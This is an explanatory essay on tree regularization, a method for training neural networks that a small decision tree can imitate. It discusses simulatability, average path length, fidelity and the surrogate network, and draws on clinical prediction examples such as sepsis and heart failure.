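# Tree regularization and training neural networks that people can simulate

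## What it means for a person to simulate a model

A model's simulatability is how readily a person can take an input and work out the model's prediction by hand in reasonable time. A person can do this with a small decision tree, a chart of yes/no questions that leads to a prediction, but not with most neural networks, which are large formulas whose adjustable numbers, called weights, a computer sets by working through examples. Tree regularization trains a network so that a small decision tree can closely imitate it. It treats the size of that tree as a measure of how hard the network is to follow, and training penalizes that size along with prediction errors. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method on medical and speech data. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), which shares an author with the first paper, Finale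 Doshi-Velez of Harvard, also pursues simulatability but measures it directly by timing people. Its method searches a collection of accurate models for the one whose predictions people work out fastest.

A clinician deciding whether an injured patient needs a neck scan can simulate NEXUS, an emergency-medicine rule that *Comparison of Cervical Spine Injury Clinical Prediction Rules for Children* evaluates alongside two others. NEXUS amounts to a decision tree with five questions in a row: whether the patient has tenderness along the midline of the neck, any sign of intoxication, reduced alertness, a neurological deficit, or a painful injury elsewhere that could distract from the neck. The rule recommends imaging if any answer is yes. Collecting the answers can take longer than using them, since part of the alertness check is whether the patient can remember three objects for five minutes.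 Once they have the answers, clinicians can reach the output in seconds and know which question decided it.

Wu and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, on intensive-care records. Every hour, the network takes in 35 vital signs and laboratory results and predicts five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation. The largest version has 41,400 weights, and nearly all of them are used at every hourly step. The average record covers 15 hours, so a prediction at the end of such a record takes roughly 600,000 multiplications. A clinician working out that prediction by hand for a patient with sepsis, at one multiplication per second and without sleep, would need about a week.

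### Lipton's definition and its neighbours

Wu and colleagues quote a definition from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and Lipton separated several meanings of the word. By his definition, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

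He then points out that this could refer to either the size of the whole model or the work behind a single prediction. In a decision tree, the gap between the two grows quickly with depth. A full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, but a prediction for one patient requires answering only ten. Tree regularization counts the questions needed for an average input, which suits a clinician checking one patient better than an auditor who wants to read the entire model.

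Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also denies that any family of models is inherently simulatable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, still sorts models by Lipton's categories and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

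Some researchers who worry about controlling very capable AI systems find the definition unhelpful. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that if a person can step through a model's procedure, the model must perform at human level or below. A commenter on the post replies that training might discover a radically simple rule that nobody had thought of but anybody could apply, though the commenter adds that deep learning does not work this way. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because carrying out a procedure takes much less ability than inventing it.

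Simulatability is useful in practice because it makes errors visible. Lipton recounts the case of a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn that treatment. A doctor who works through a tree and reaches a branch where asthma lowers the risk has a chance to object.

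Lipton's paper describes two other notions of transparency, and a model can have either without being simulatable. Decomposability means that each part of the model makes sense on its own, such as a tree's test of whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, or a weight in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A linear model with ten thousand meaningful features is decomposable but too large to compute by hand. Even its weights can mislead, since the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Tree regularization provides neither property, because the network's units and the process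 that set them remain as obscure as before.

### Why a list of important features is not enough

Most methods for explaining neural networks are applied after training and don't change the network. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, some retrieve similar past cases, and some fit a simple model around one input. Lipton considers it an advantage that these methods don't reduce accuracy, but he warns that their explanations may be plausible and wrong. Changing a single pixel can make a highlighted image look quite different.

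The most common kind of explanation, a list of features in order of importance, does not give a person enough information to simulate a model. The ADHERE tree estimates the risk that a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. According to *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure*, it compares blood urea nitrogen with a threshold of 43 mg/dl, then systolic blood pressure with 115 mm Hg, then serum creatinine with 2.75 mg/dl, and sorts patients into groups whose risk of death runs from 2.1% to 21.9%. A perfect feature list for this tree would name urea nitrogen, blood pressure and creatinine. Someone with that list and all three of a patient's measurements still could not tell which group the patient belongs in, because the list leaves out the thresholds and the order of the comparisons.

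Scoring each feature gives a person only limited help in simulating a model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common scoring methods, satisfy completeness, which means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. Suppose one model outputs 1 when a laboratory value is between 2 and 4 and 0 otherwise, while another outputs 1 for every value above 2 and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a value of 3 and a baseline of 0, the value gets a score of 1 under both models. If the value rises to 5, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1, a difference the reader could not have predicted from the scores.

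*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalizes this kind of example. It shows that, for moderately rich classes of models and without strong extra assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, we cannot conclude that a user of these scores does better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves on altered inputs. The scores may still be useful for other purposes, but the theorem supports the remark by Wu and colleagues that lists of features are not sufficient to simulate a prediction.

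### How to tell whether people can simulate a model

Simulatability is a claim about people, and tests of it can be more or less realistic. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe three kinds of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users perform the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher measures how well they do. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so lay participants can take part and the study costs less. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. Instead, the researcher computes a number from the model, such as the depth of a tree, and uses it as an interpretability proxy, a substitute for measuring interpretability directly.

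Proxies are popular because they are easy to compute and a computer can optimize them millions of times over. Doshi-Velez and Kim say proxies best suit classes of models that have already been validated, for instance in experiments on people. They list which proxies fit which real tasks as an open problem. Tree regularization optimizes a proxy, while Lage and colleagues optimize a human-grounded measure, the time people take. Neither paper tests whether its models help doctors treat patients better.

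For human-grounded studies, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish two tasks. In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. With the ADHERE tree, forward simulation means placing a patient in a risk group. Counterfactual simulation means recognizing that a patient in the highest-risk group would have been in a lower one with a systolic pressure of 120 instead of 110. Anyone who has the whole tree can do the first task by answering its questions, and the second by trying other values and answering them again. Wu and colleagues say that clinicians could audit a simulatable model this way, by checking how its output shifts under small changes to the input.

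### Training, penalties and scores

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. Training starts from random weights. The computer makes predictions for examples with known outcomes, measures the error with a formula called the training loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. For yes/no outcomes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

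A network with enough weights can fit accidents in its training examples that will not recur in new ones. To discourage this, researchers add a penalty on the weights. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, training looks for the weights W that minimize

$$\lambda\,\Psi(W) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n(x_n, W))$$

where x is an input, y its true outcome, ŷ the network's prediction, Ψ the penalty, and λ the penalty strength, a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts against prediction error. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes. As λ grows, training accepts more error in exchange for a smaller penalty. Researchers rarely know the best value beforehand, so they try many: on the sepsis data the tested values ran from 0.01 to 9,000.

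The two standard penalties are L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2, the sum of their squares. A pair of weights 2 and 2 has the same L1 penalty as a pair 4 and 0. The L2 penalty is 8 for the first pair and 16 for the second, so L2 favours many small weights. L2 also pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, while L1 pushes with constant strength, so L1 tends to reduce unhelpful weights all the way to zero. In a linear model, a zero weight removes a feature from the sum and saves the reader a step. In a network, it removes one connection among thousands, and Wu and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees a more interpretable result. Their method keeps the formula above but replaces Ψ with a measure of the tree that imitates the network.

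Comparing models fairly requires data that was not used in training. Researchers therefore divide their examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as λ, and a test set for the final score. They need the separate test set because the setting that did best on the validation data may have done so partly by luck. For sepsis, Wu and colleagues had 11,786 patients and used 7,070 for training and 1,769 for validation. They give the size of the test set as 294, but the other figures leave 2,947, so the last digit is probably missing. Lage and colleagues have no test set because they use accuracy only to decide which models to include in their collection.

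The score in most of these experiments is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Mortality Prediction in Heart Failure Patients* (Palmer, Gismondi and colleagues, 2025) shows why accuracy is not enough. Of the study's 5,602 patients, 6.2% died in hospital, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right almost 94% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. On the study's test patients, the ADHERE tree reached an AUC of 0.634, and a model that adds up many trees, too large to work through by hand, reached 0.721.

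Simulatability may explain only part of that gap. The larger model was trained on patients from the same hospital as the test patients, while other researchers had built ADHERE on a different population more than a decade earlier. The test set also included only about 70 deaths, so both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 0.566 to 0.702 for ADHERE and 0.652 to 0.790 for the larger model.

### Many networks that predict about equally well

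Tree regularization and the search by human timing are both based on the premise that many different networks predict about equally well on the same data. If so, training might produce one that is easier to simulate with little loss of accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best.

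There is good evidence that such sets are large. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that changing the random start or the order of the training examples typically produces a different network with nearly identical performance on new data. The sepsis experiments also suggest this. Wu and colleagues trained GRUs with memories of 5 to 100 numbers (645 to 41,400 weights), and all of them predicted death in hospital with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76. The trees that imitated them differed much more. Summed over the five outcomes, an average patient's path through the trees had 45 questions for the smallest network and 94 for the largest.

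The existence of many accurate models does not by itself show that one of them is simple. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues that a large and varied set of accurate models probably contains an interpretable one, though she grants that it may be hard to find. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves, under stated assumptions, that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists, but describes showing this for a particular dataset as generally challenging. Wu and colleagues write only that "one might hope" to find more interpretable networks of equal accuracy.

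Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the same premise. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) she claims that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular data with noisy outcomes. Where that holds, a hospital could train a small tree directly instead of a network, and tree regularization would add little. It is useful only for problems where the network predicts better than any small tree and some equally good network is still easy to imitate. Later sections test this on the sepsis, HIV and speech data.

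Equally accurate models can also make different predictions for the same input. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measures disagreement among good models separately from their number, as the share of inputs on which at least two of them give different answers. Replacing a network with an equally accurate one that is easier to simulate can therefore change the predictions for some patients, even when the AUC stays the same.

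## Average path length: how large a tree is needed to mimic a network

Researchers were imitating neural networks with decision trees two decades before tree regularization. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a mimic tree, which is a decision tree trained to reproduce a network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. TREPAN feeds inputs to the trained network and records the outputs without using the network's weights, so it would work just as well on any other opaque model.

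Ordinary tree-building programs divide their examples into smaller and smaller groups, so near the bottom of the tree they have only a handful of examples for choosing each test. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can use the network to label new examples. It considers at least 1,000 inputs for every test, and when real examples run out, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path. It draws each feature separately, so some artificial patients may combine values that no real patient would have. TREPAN always extends the tree where the tree and the network disagree on the most inputs. It also allows compound tests, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

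On heart-disease data from 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly and the mimic tree 81.8%. A tree that the standard program C4.5 grew directly from the true diagnoses classified 71.0% correctly. The mimic tree averaged 11.8 tests and the C4.5 tree 17.5, but the mimic tree's compound tests contained 20.8 conditions in total, while each C4.5 test had only one. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility because they considered comprehensibility itself "problematic to measure". On the heart data, the mimic tree is smaller than the C4.5 tree when size is counted in tests, but larger when it is counted in conditions.

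### The algorithm

TREPAN leaves the network as it is. Wu and colleagues wanted to use the size of the mimic tree as a penalty during training, which meant reducing the tree to a single number. They compute it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of example inputs, and turn each predicted probability into a yes or a no by comparing it with a cutoff.
2. Grow a decision tree that predicts these yes/no answers from the inputs. At each point, the program looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the yeses from the noes.
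3. Prune the tree, which means cutting off branches that contribute little.
4. Send every input down the tree, count the tests it passes through, and average the counts.

In symbols, for a network with weights W and N example inputs,

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n)$$

This average path length, Ω(W), replaces Ψ(W) in the training formula. It changes in jumps as the weights shift, so training uses a smooth estimate of it, which the next section explains.

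Suppose the tree sorts 1,000 patients, and 600 reach a prediction after one test, 300 after two and 100 after three. They take 600 + 600 + 300 = 1,500 tests in total, so the average path length is 1.5. Adding up the number of patients at each test gives the same total, because all 1,000 take the first test, 400 take a second and 100 take a third. Published trees often show the number of examples at each test, so readers can calculate the average from the figure.

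### Average path or total size

A tree with many tests can still have a short average path. In a tree with 16 tests, for example, 95% of inputs might reach a prediction after the first test, while the other 5% enter a balanced subtree and take four more. The average path length would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. A balanced tree with three tests sends every input through two, so its average is 2. Tree regularization would penalize the three-test tree more heavily.

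Wu and colleagues chose average path length because it is the number of true-or-false checks that a typical prediction takes. They worry that penalizing total size would count against an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly but needs more complex logic for a few outliers.

In medicine, however, the outliers may be the patients who matter most. If the 5% on the long path are the ones close to death, the doctor has the most tests to work through for the patients a mistake would harm most, yet these patients barely change the average. Five tests are still quick to do, but an auditor must examine 16 thresholds instead of three. The average also depends on the mix of patients in the example data. In a hospital where half the patients belonged to the difficult group, the same 16-test tree would average three tests per patient.

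Wu and colleagues seem to judge trees partly by total size. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, the journal version of the method, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) print two mimic trees for GRUs trained on artificial sequences with 14 yes/no inputs at each step. The tree for the weakly penalized network has nine tests, and they describe it as large and difficult to interpret. The tree for the strongly penalized network has three. The example counts in the two trees give average path lengths of 2.96 and 1.63. About half the examples go through one test in the larger tree, and only 15% go through the maximum of eight. If that tree is difficult to interpret, its average path length of about three does not reflect most of the difficulty.

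Averages recovered this way are also much lower than the path lengths the papers report. With 14 yes/no inputs, no path can contain more than 14 useful tests, but the figures that Wu and colleagues gave for this task in 2017 are mostly between 17 and 37. For sepsis, the journal version shows the mimic trees for four of the five outcomes at a penalty strength of 2,000, and they average 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.2 tests. The 2017 paper lists a total of 48.2 for all five outcomes at that strength, which would leave about 40 tests for the fifth. The published figures probably count something other than the tests an input goes through in the printed trees, so it seems safer to use them to rank models than to read them as numbers of tests. The same applies to the totals of 45 and 94 for the smallest and largest sepsis networks.

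### Fidelity

A short tree is a poor guide to a network that behaves differently from it. Craven and Shavlik therefore measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the mimic tree and the network give the same prediction. Their TREPAN trees had fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%. Wu and colleagues adopted the same measure.

When the network and the tree disagree, the tree is sometimes right. In one of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, recognizing promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, and they agreed on 85.7% of cases. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the models is right in every disagreement, and the tree must have been right in about two out of five.

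High fidelity, like high accuracy, is easy to achieve when one answer is rare. If a network predicts death for 7% of patients, a tree with no tests that always predicts survival agrees with it 93% of the time, but doesn't show which patients the network expects to die. One of the printed sepsis trees comes close to this. It concerns the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the network gives the rarer answer for only 1,609 of 100,852 patient-hours. A tree with no tests would match the network on 98.4% of those hours. The actual tree has four tests and matches it on 99.0%, but it identifies only 1,024 of the 1,609 rare answers, or 64%. To avoid this problem, researchers could report agreement separately for each of the network's two answers, or print the fidelity of a tree with no tests next to that of the real one.

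The penalty does not reward the tree for matching the network's predictions. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues write that they keep the accuracy setting of the tree-building program fixed, which forces the tree to model the network well. But for the clinical and speech data they also require every end point of the tree to hold at least 1,000 examples, so a pattern in the network's predictions that covers fewer examples cannot get its own branch. In the tree for death in hospital, one end point holds exactly 1,000 patient-hours, and the network's predictions there split 486 to 514, so the tree does barely better than chance on those hours. A short average path can therefore come from a simple network or from a network with patterns too small for the tree to capture.

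### Models and inputs that suit trees badly

Some simple models need a large mimic tree. Suppose a network predicts "yes" whenever two inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. A person can apply that rule with one addition and one comparison. Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares a single input with a threshold, so the tree can only follow the diagonal boundary as a staircase. One such tree cuts the range of one input into 16 equal strips and tests the other input once in each strip. It has 31 tests, uses five of them for each pair of inputs, and disagrees with the network on 1.6% of pairs. Cutting the disagreement to 0.8% takes 63 tests, with six for each pair.

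The average path length may not reflect much of this growth. A tree can instead halve the range of one input and then the range of the other, dividing the square into quarters. The boundary crosses only two of the quarters, so half the points need only two tests, and the rest repeat the procedure in a smaller square. The average is then 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four, even though the total number of tests grows without limit as the staircase becomes finer. This works less well when a model adds up dozens of inputs, because each input then determines only a small part of the sum.

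Average path length measures how closely a model resembles a decision tree, so models that are simple in other ways can still have long paths. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, is one example. On the sepsis task, which has 35 inputs, Wu and colleagues report a path length of about 32 for it, summed over the five outcomes. The smallest GRU has a path length of 45, which is not much higher considering that it repeats hundreds of multiplications for every hour of the patient's stay. A person with a calculator could work out one logistic regression prediction in a few minutes.

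Some inputs mean nothing to the person reading the tree. Wu and colleagues left pixels as an open problem in 2017, and in the journal version they state that a decision tree on raw pixels is not simulatable. It could be simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone can look up a pixel's brightness and compare it with a threshold. But the reader would have little chance of noticing a mistake, because people don't know whether pixel 412 should be brighter than 0.3. For images, Wu and colleagues grew the trees on rectangular patches instead.

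At the other extreme is a network that gives everyone the same answer. Its mimic tree has no tests, so its average path length is zero, the best possible score. One model in the 2017 sepsis results has that value. Such a network's probabilities can still be better than random, because the tree imitates only its yes/no answers. The journal version, however, equates a path length near zero with random choice. Suppose a network gives every patient a probability of death between 1% and 40%. With a cutoff of 50%, it predicts survival for all of them and the path length is zero, but it might still rank the patients very well and have a high AUC. The empty tree would not help a clinician who used those probabilities to decide whom to see first.

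### From a short tree to a simulatable network

Calling a network simulatable because its mimic tree is short takes several steps:

1. The mimic tree has a short average path.
2. People can work through a tree with a short average path in reasonable time.
3. The tree gives the same predictions as the network.
4. So people can work out the network's predictions in reasonable time.
5. So the network is simulatable.

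The claim that people can work through such trees needs to be tested on people, and a later section covers that evidence. The claim is plausible for a single prediction when the features are familiar, and the sepsis trees look easy enough, since they average between one and three tests per prediction.

The claim that the tree gives the same predictions is weaker, since the fidelities that Wu and colleagues measured on clinical data are all below 100%. In the journal version, they call a fidelity of 1 (perfect agreement) in some sense "undesirable", because they hope the network will use its extra flexibility on examples that a simple tree would struggle with. This is reasonable, since a network that always agreed with a small tree would be redundant. But it also means that a person who follows the tree is most likely to mispredict the network on the cases that justify having one.

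Recurrent networks such as the GRU add another source of disagreement. The printed sepsis trees test only the patient's current measurements, while the network's prediction also depends on earlier hours through its memory. The network can therefore give different predictions for two patients with identical readings this hour and different histories, but the tree always gives them the same one.

Even perfect agreement between the tree and the network would not make the network simulatable by Lipton's definition, which requires a person to step through the model's own calculations. A person following the tree uses none of the network's thousands of weights. This would hardly matter if the tree matched the network on every possible input, because a hospital could use the tree instead. When the match is partial, the person is simulating a different model that usually gives the same answer.

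Partial agreement between tree and network is a particular problem for clinicians who audit the network by changing a patient's values. Researchers measure fidelity on patients like those in the training data, and an altered patient may not resemble any of them. TREPAN's artificial inputs help because they include unusual combinations of values, but Wu and colleagues grow their trees only on the example inputs.

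A short, faithful mimic tree gives people a good guess at what the network will predict. It can also expose some serious errors. If the tree has a branch where asthma lowers the risk, the network very probably makes this mistake for many patients. If the tree has no such branch, the network could still make the mistake for a group too small to get its own end point. A hospital could also run both models on every patient and warn the clinician when they disagree. The clinician would then know that the tree does not explain that prediction, but would not know what does.

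### Penalizing distance from any interpretable algorithm

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post about making AI systems easier to inspect, treats tree regularization as one case of a general recipe. The post proposes taking an algorithm that people already understand, measuring how well it can approximate the network, and penalizing the network heavily during training if no known algorithm of this kind comes close. Wu and colleagues' tree regularization instead penalizes the size of the tree and relies on the tree-building program for the approximation.

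The post also counts procedures other than decision trees as interpretable. One example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. A person who had studied it for a few hours could carry it out with pen and paper, though it might take a very long time, whereas nobody could do that with a large table of weights. The post does not explain how to measure a network's distance from such a procedure, and ends with the question of whether the idea can be extended beyond trees. Its answer to whether tree-regularized networks are themselves simulatable is "Strictly speaking, no", because a person with the tree can only make an approximate inference about the network.

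One commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the network and the tree disagree. The post's writer answered that the aim was a network that is easier to inspect, not necessarily through the tree, but admitted to having no good response for someone who does rely on the tree. This answer needs evidence that a network with a short mimic tree is also easier to inspect in other ways, because average path length does not measure anything inside the network. Another commenter expected that a complex task such as image classification would require a large tree for decent accuracy even with the penalty, and considered large trees as uninterpretable as networks.

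The hardest objection to answer seems to be that there is no reason to keep the network. One commenter suggested that if the mimic tree is about as accurate, people could use the tree and treat the network as a convenient intermediate stage, since gradual adjustment of weights works well on networks and cannot be applied directly to trees. The TREPAN results give this some support. On the four datasets that Craven and Shavlik tried, the mimic tree was 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the network and 1.1 to 10.8 points more accurate than the C4.5 tree. People who use only the mimic tree can work through the model that makes the decision, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Wu and colleagues find that trees trained directly on the true outcomes are less accurate than their networks. Testing the commenter's suggestion would instead require comparing the network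 with its own mimic tree, because that difference in accuracy is what a hospital would give up by using only the tree.

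## Turning path length into a training penalty

During training, the computer decides which way to shift each weight by calculating how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per weight.

Average path length has no useful gradient. Suppose a network gives a patient a 47% probability of death and the cutoff is 50%. A slight change to one weight might raise the probability to 47.1%, but the network's yes/no answer is still no. The tree-building program uses the yes/no answers, not the probabilities, so it grows the same tree and the average path length does not change. The gradient is therefore almost always zero. When a patient's probability does cross 50%, the answer changes, the tree may gain or lose a branch, and the path length jumps. Adding the path length directly to the training loss would therefore give gradient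 descent no information about how to adjust the weights to shorten the paths.

Wu and colleagues tried search methods that don't compute the gradient directly, including estimating it from small perturbations and using Nelder-Mead, which compares the results at a handful of trial points and moves away from the worst. They found that such methods either needed an unreasonable amount of computation or were prone to getting stuck in poor solutions. In their later experiments, collecting 1,000 path lengths took about 5.9 seconds, or 6 milliseconds each. By a rough calculation, nudging each of the 41,400 weights in the largest sepsis network and growing a new tree every time would therefore take about four minutes for a single adjustment. Training on the sepsis data makes about 8,400 adjustments, so the full run would take more than three weeks.

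### A second network that estimates path length

Wu and colleagues' solution is a second network, which they call the surrogate, that estimates the average path length. It takes all of the main network's weights as input and outputs a single number. Its one hidden layer has 25 units that apply smooth functions to their sums, so the estimate changes gradually with the main network's weights and has a gradient.

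The estimator needs its own training examples. Each one is a pair: a list of weights W_j that the main network had at some moment, and the true average path length Ω(W_j), which comes from growing and pruning a tree. With J such pairs, training looks for the estimator's own weights, ξ, that minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

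The first part is the squared error of the estimates. The second is an ordinary L2 penalty on the estimator's weights, with a strength of ε. The main network's weights then minimize

$$\lambda\,\hat{\Omega}(W, \xi) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n(x_n, W))$$

Only ξ changes in the estimator's formula, where the lists W_j are data, and only W changes in the main network's formula, where ξ is constant. The tree-building program only has to supply numbers to the estimator's formula, not a gradient.

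With a single layer of 25 units, the estimate has the form

$$\hat{\Omega}(W, \xi) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{25} a_k\, g(b_k \cdot W + d_k)$$

where g is the smooth curve, b_k is the list of weights connecting unit k to every weight of the main network, and a_k, c and d_k are single numbers. Its gradient with respect to W is the sum of the 25 lists b_k, each multiplied by some number. Until the estimator changes, the penalty can therefore push the main network's weights only along combinations of 25 directions, however many weights there are.

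On the sepsis data, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the GRU on the next 256 patients and add up the prediction loss.
2. Put the GRU's current weights through the estimator, multiply the estimated path length by λ, and add the result to the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of this total and shift each of the GRU's weights slightly.
4. Run the GRU on the reference examples with its new weights, grow and prune a tree, and store the weights together with the tree's average path length as a new pair.

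The GRU trains for 300 epochs, each a 28-step pass through all 7,070 training patients. Training pauses at intervals to refit the estimator with 5,000 passes over the stored pairs.

When opposite changes to a weight would reduce the prediction loss and the path-length penalty, the penalty strength λ determines which way training moves the weight. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 would lower the prediction loss by 0.05 but raise the estimated path length by 0.002 tests. At λ = 100, the penalty would grow by 0.2 and the total by 0.15, so training lowers the weight, which makes predictions slightly worse. At λ = 10, the penalty would grow by only 0.02 and the total would fall by 0.03, so training raises the weight.

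### Keeping the estimates accurate

Early in training, the estimator has few examples to learn from. Each training step adds only one pair, while the input has thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues add examples in two ways. They draw weight lists at random and grow a tree for each, which takes little compute. Before the real training begins, they also train several GRUs without any penalty from different random starts and store the weights that these networks pass through. These restarts take more compute, but their weights come from networks that have learned something about the data.

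The stored pairs go out of date as the main network moves far from its early weights. The estimator therefore trains only on pairs from a moving window of recent epochs, plus the random examples. The program also refits it every 25 epochs on the clinical and speech data and every 50 on the artificial sequences. In plots over the course of training, the estimated path lengths follow the true ones much more closely with random weight lists and periodic refitting than without them.

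The size of the estimator matters too. With 100 units instead of 25, it predicted path lengths extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse, which is typical of overfitting. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues also argue for a small estimator because a complex one would not preserve interpretability. This is unconvincing, because the clinician gets the mimic tree and nobody has to read the estimator, which has no use once training ends.

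These measures were not enough. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) report in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that even a single estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Runs from different random starts often ended in different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable".

The 2017 paper had been more optimistic. It reported ten runs on the artificial sequences with a strong penalty, seven of which produced trees with the same structure. According to the paper, the other three trees shared the same splits and features. The trees in Wu and colleagues' journal version do not quite support this. The first seven inputs in this dataset carry information about the outcome, and the other seven are noise. The common tree tests three of the informative inputs. One of the ten runs produced a tree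 that tests four inputs, two of them noise, and shares only one input with the common tree. A clinician given that tree would get a wrong idea of what determines the outcome.

The regional paper trains a separate estimator for each group of inputs, which makes unreliable estimates more harmful. It adds three measures to address this, and its authors expect them to help with a single estimator too.

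The program blends weight lists from recent training steps instead of drawing new ones from scratch. It draws random proportions that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that every combination is equally likely. If one weight had the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in three stored lists, and the proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%, its blended value is 0.32. The same proportions apply to every other weight. The program then grows a tree for the blended network to get its true path length, and repeats this for 100 to 1,000 blends. In a 2019 draft of the journal version, Wu and colleagues write that the earlier random lists and restarts had "introduced more noise than signal". That seems plausible, since a network with random weights can behave quite unlike the one in training.

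A weakness of blending is that with many stored lists, each gets a small proportion, so the blends all come out close to the average. With 100 stored lists, the blended values of any one weight spread only about a tenth as widely as the stored values. Most of the added examples therefore describe the network roughly as it was in the middle of the window, but the estimator has to guide the next step.

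**Fixing the random seed.** To save time, common tree-building programs consider a random sample of the features at each test. Two runs on identical yes/no answers can therefore grow different trees, so the same weights can have several path lengths. The estimator cannot predict these differences, but using the same random seed every time removes them. Wu and colleagues also suggest averaging the path length over a fixed set of seeds, so that it does not depend on one arbitrary sample of features.

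**Pruning.** A tree can contain a test whose two branches lead to the same answer. The test doesn't affect any prediction but lengthens the path, so equally accurate trees can have different path lengths. Reduced-error pruning removes every branch whose removal does not hurt performance on examples not used to build the tree. The 2017 appendix already contains a pruning procedure, although the 2019 draft presents reduced-error pruning as an addition to the original algorithm. The 2017 procedure removes a node only if doing so reduces the error, whereas the 2019 rule also removes branches that make no difference to the error.

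Wu and colleagues measured the effect of mixing and of fixed seeds in separate experiments, each with five runs of 500 epochs:

| Setting | Mean squared error | Maximum squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixing | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixing | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random seeds | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Fixed seeds | 0.024 | 0.371 |

Each measure cuts the mean squared error by almost 80%. Taking the square root gives a typical error in tests, which falls from about 0.26 to 0.12 with mixing and from about 0.34 to 0.15 with fixed seeds. The largest errors fall from about 1.0 and 1.3 tests, respectively, to about 0.6 in both cases. These errors are small for a tree with an average path of five or ten tests, but not for one with an average of two.

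A visual comparison shows the effect of these measures on a network trained to separate two colours on a plane divided into 25 regions, each with its own estimator. Without mixing, the network reached the same result as with no penalty, because the estimates were too poor to guide it. Without pruning and fixed seeds, it learned strange boundaries that did not fit the data. When the learning rate was too high, it learned a trivial boundary. Wu and colleagues explain that each step then changes the network so much that the path length swings between high and low, and the estimator effectively memorizes the value from the last epoch. With all the measures and a suitable learning rate, the network found a simple and accurate boundary in each region.

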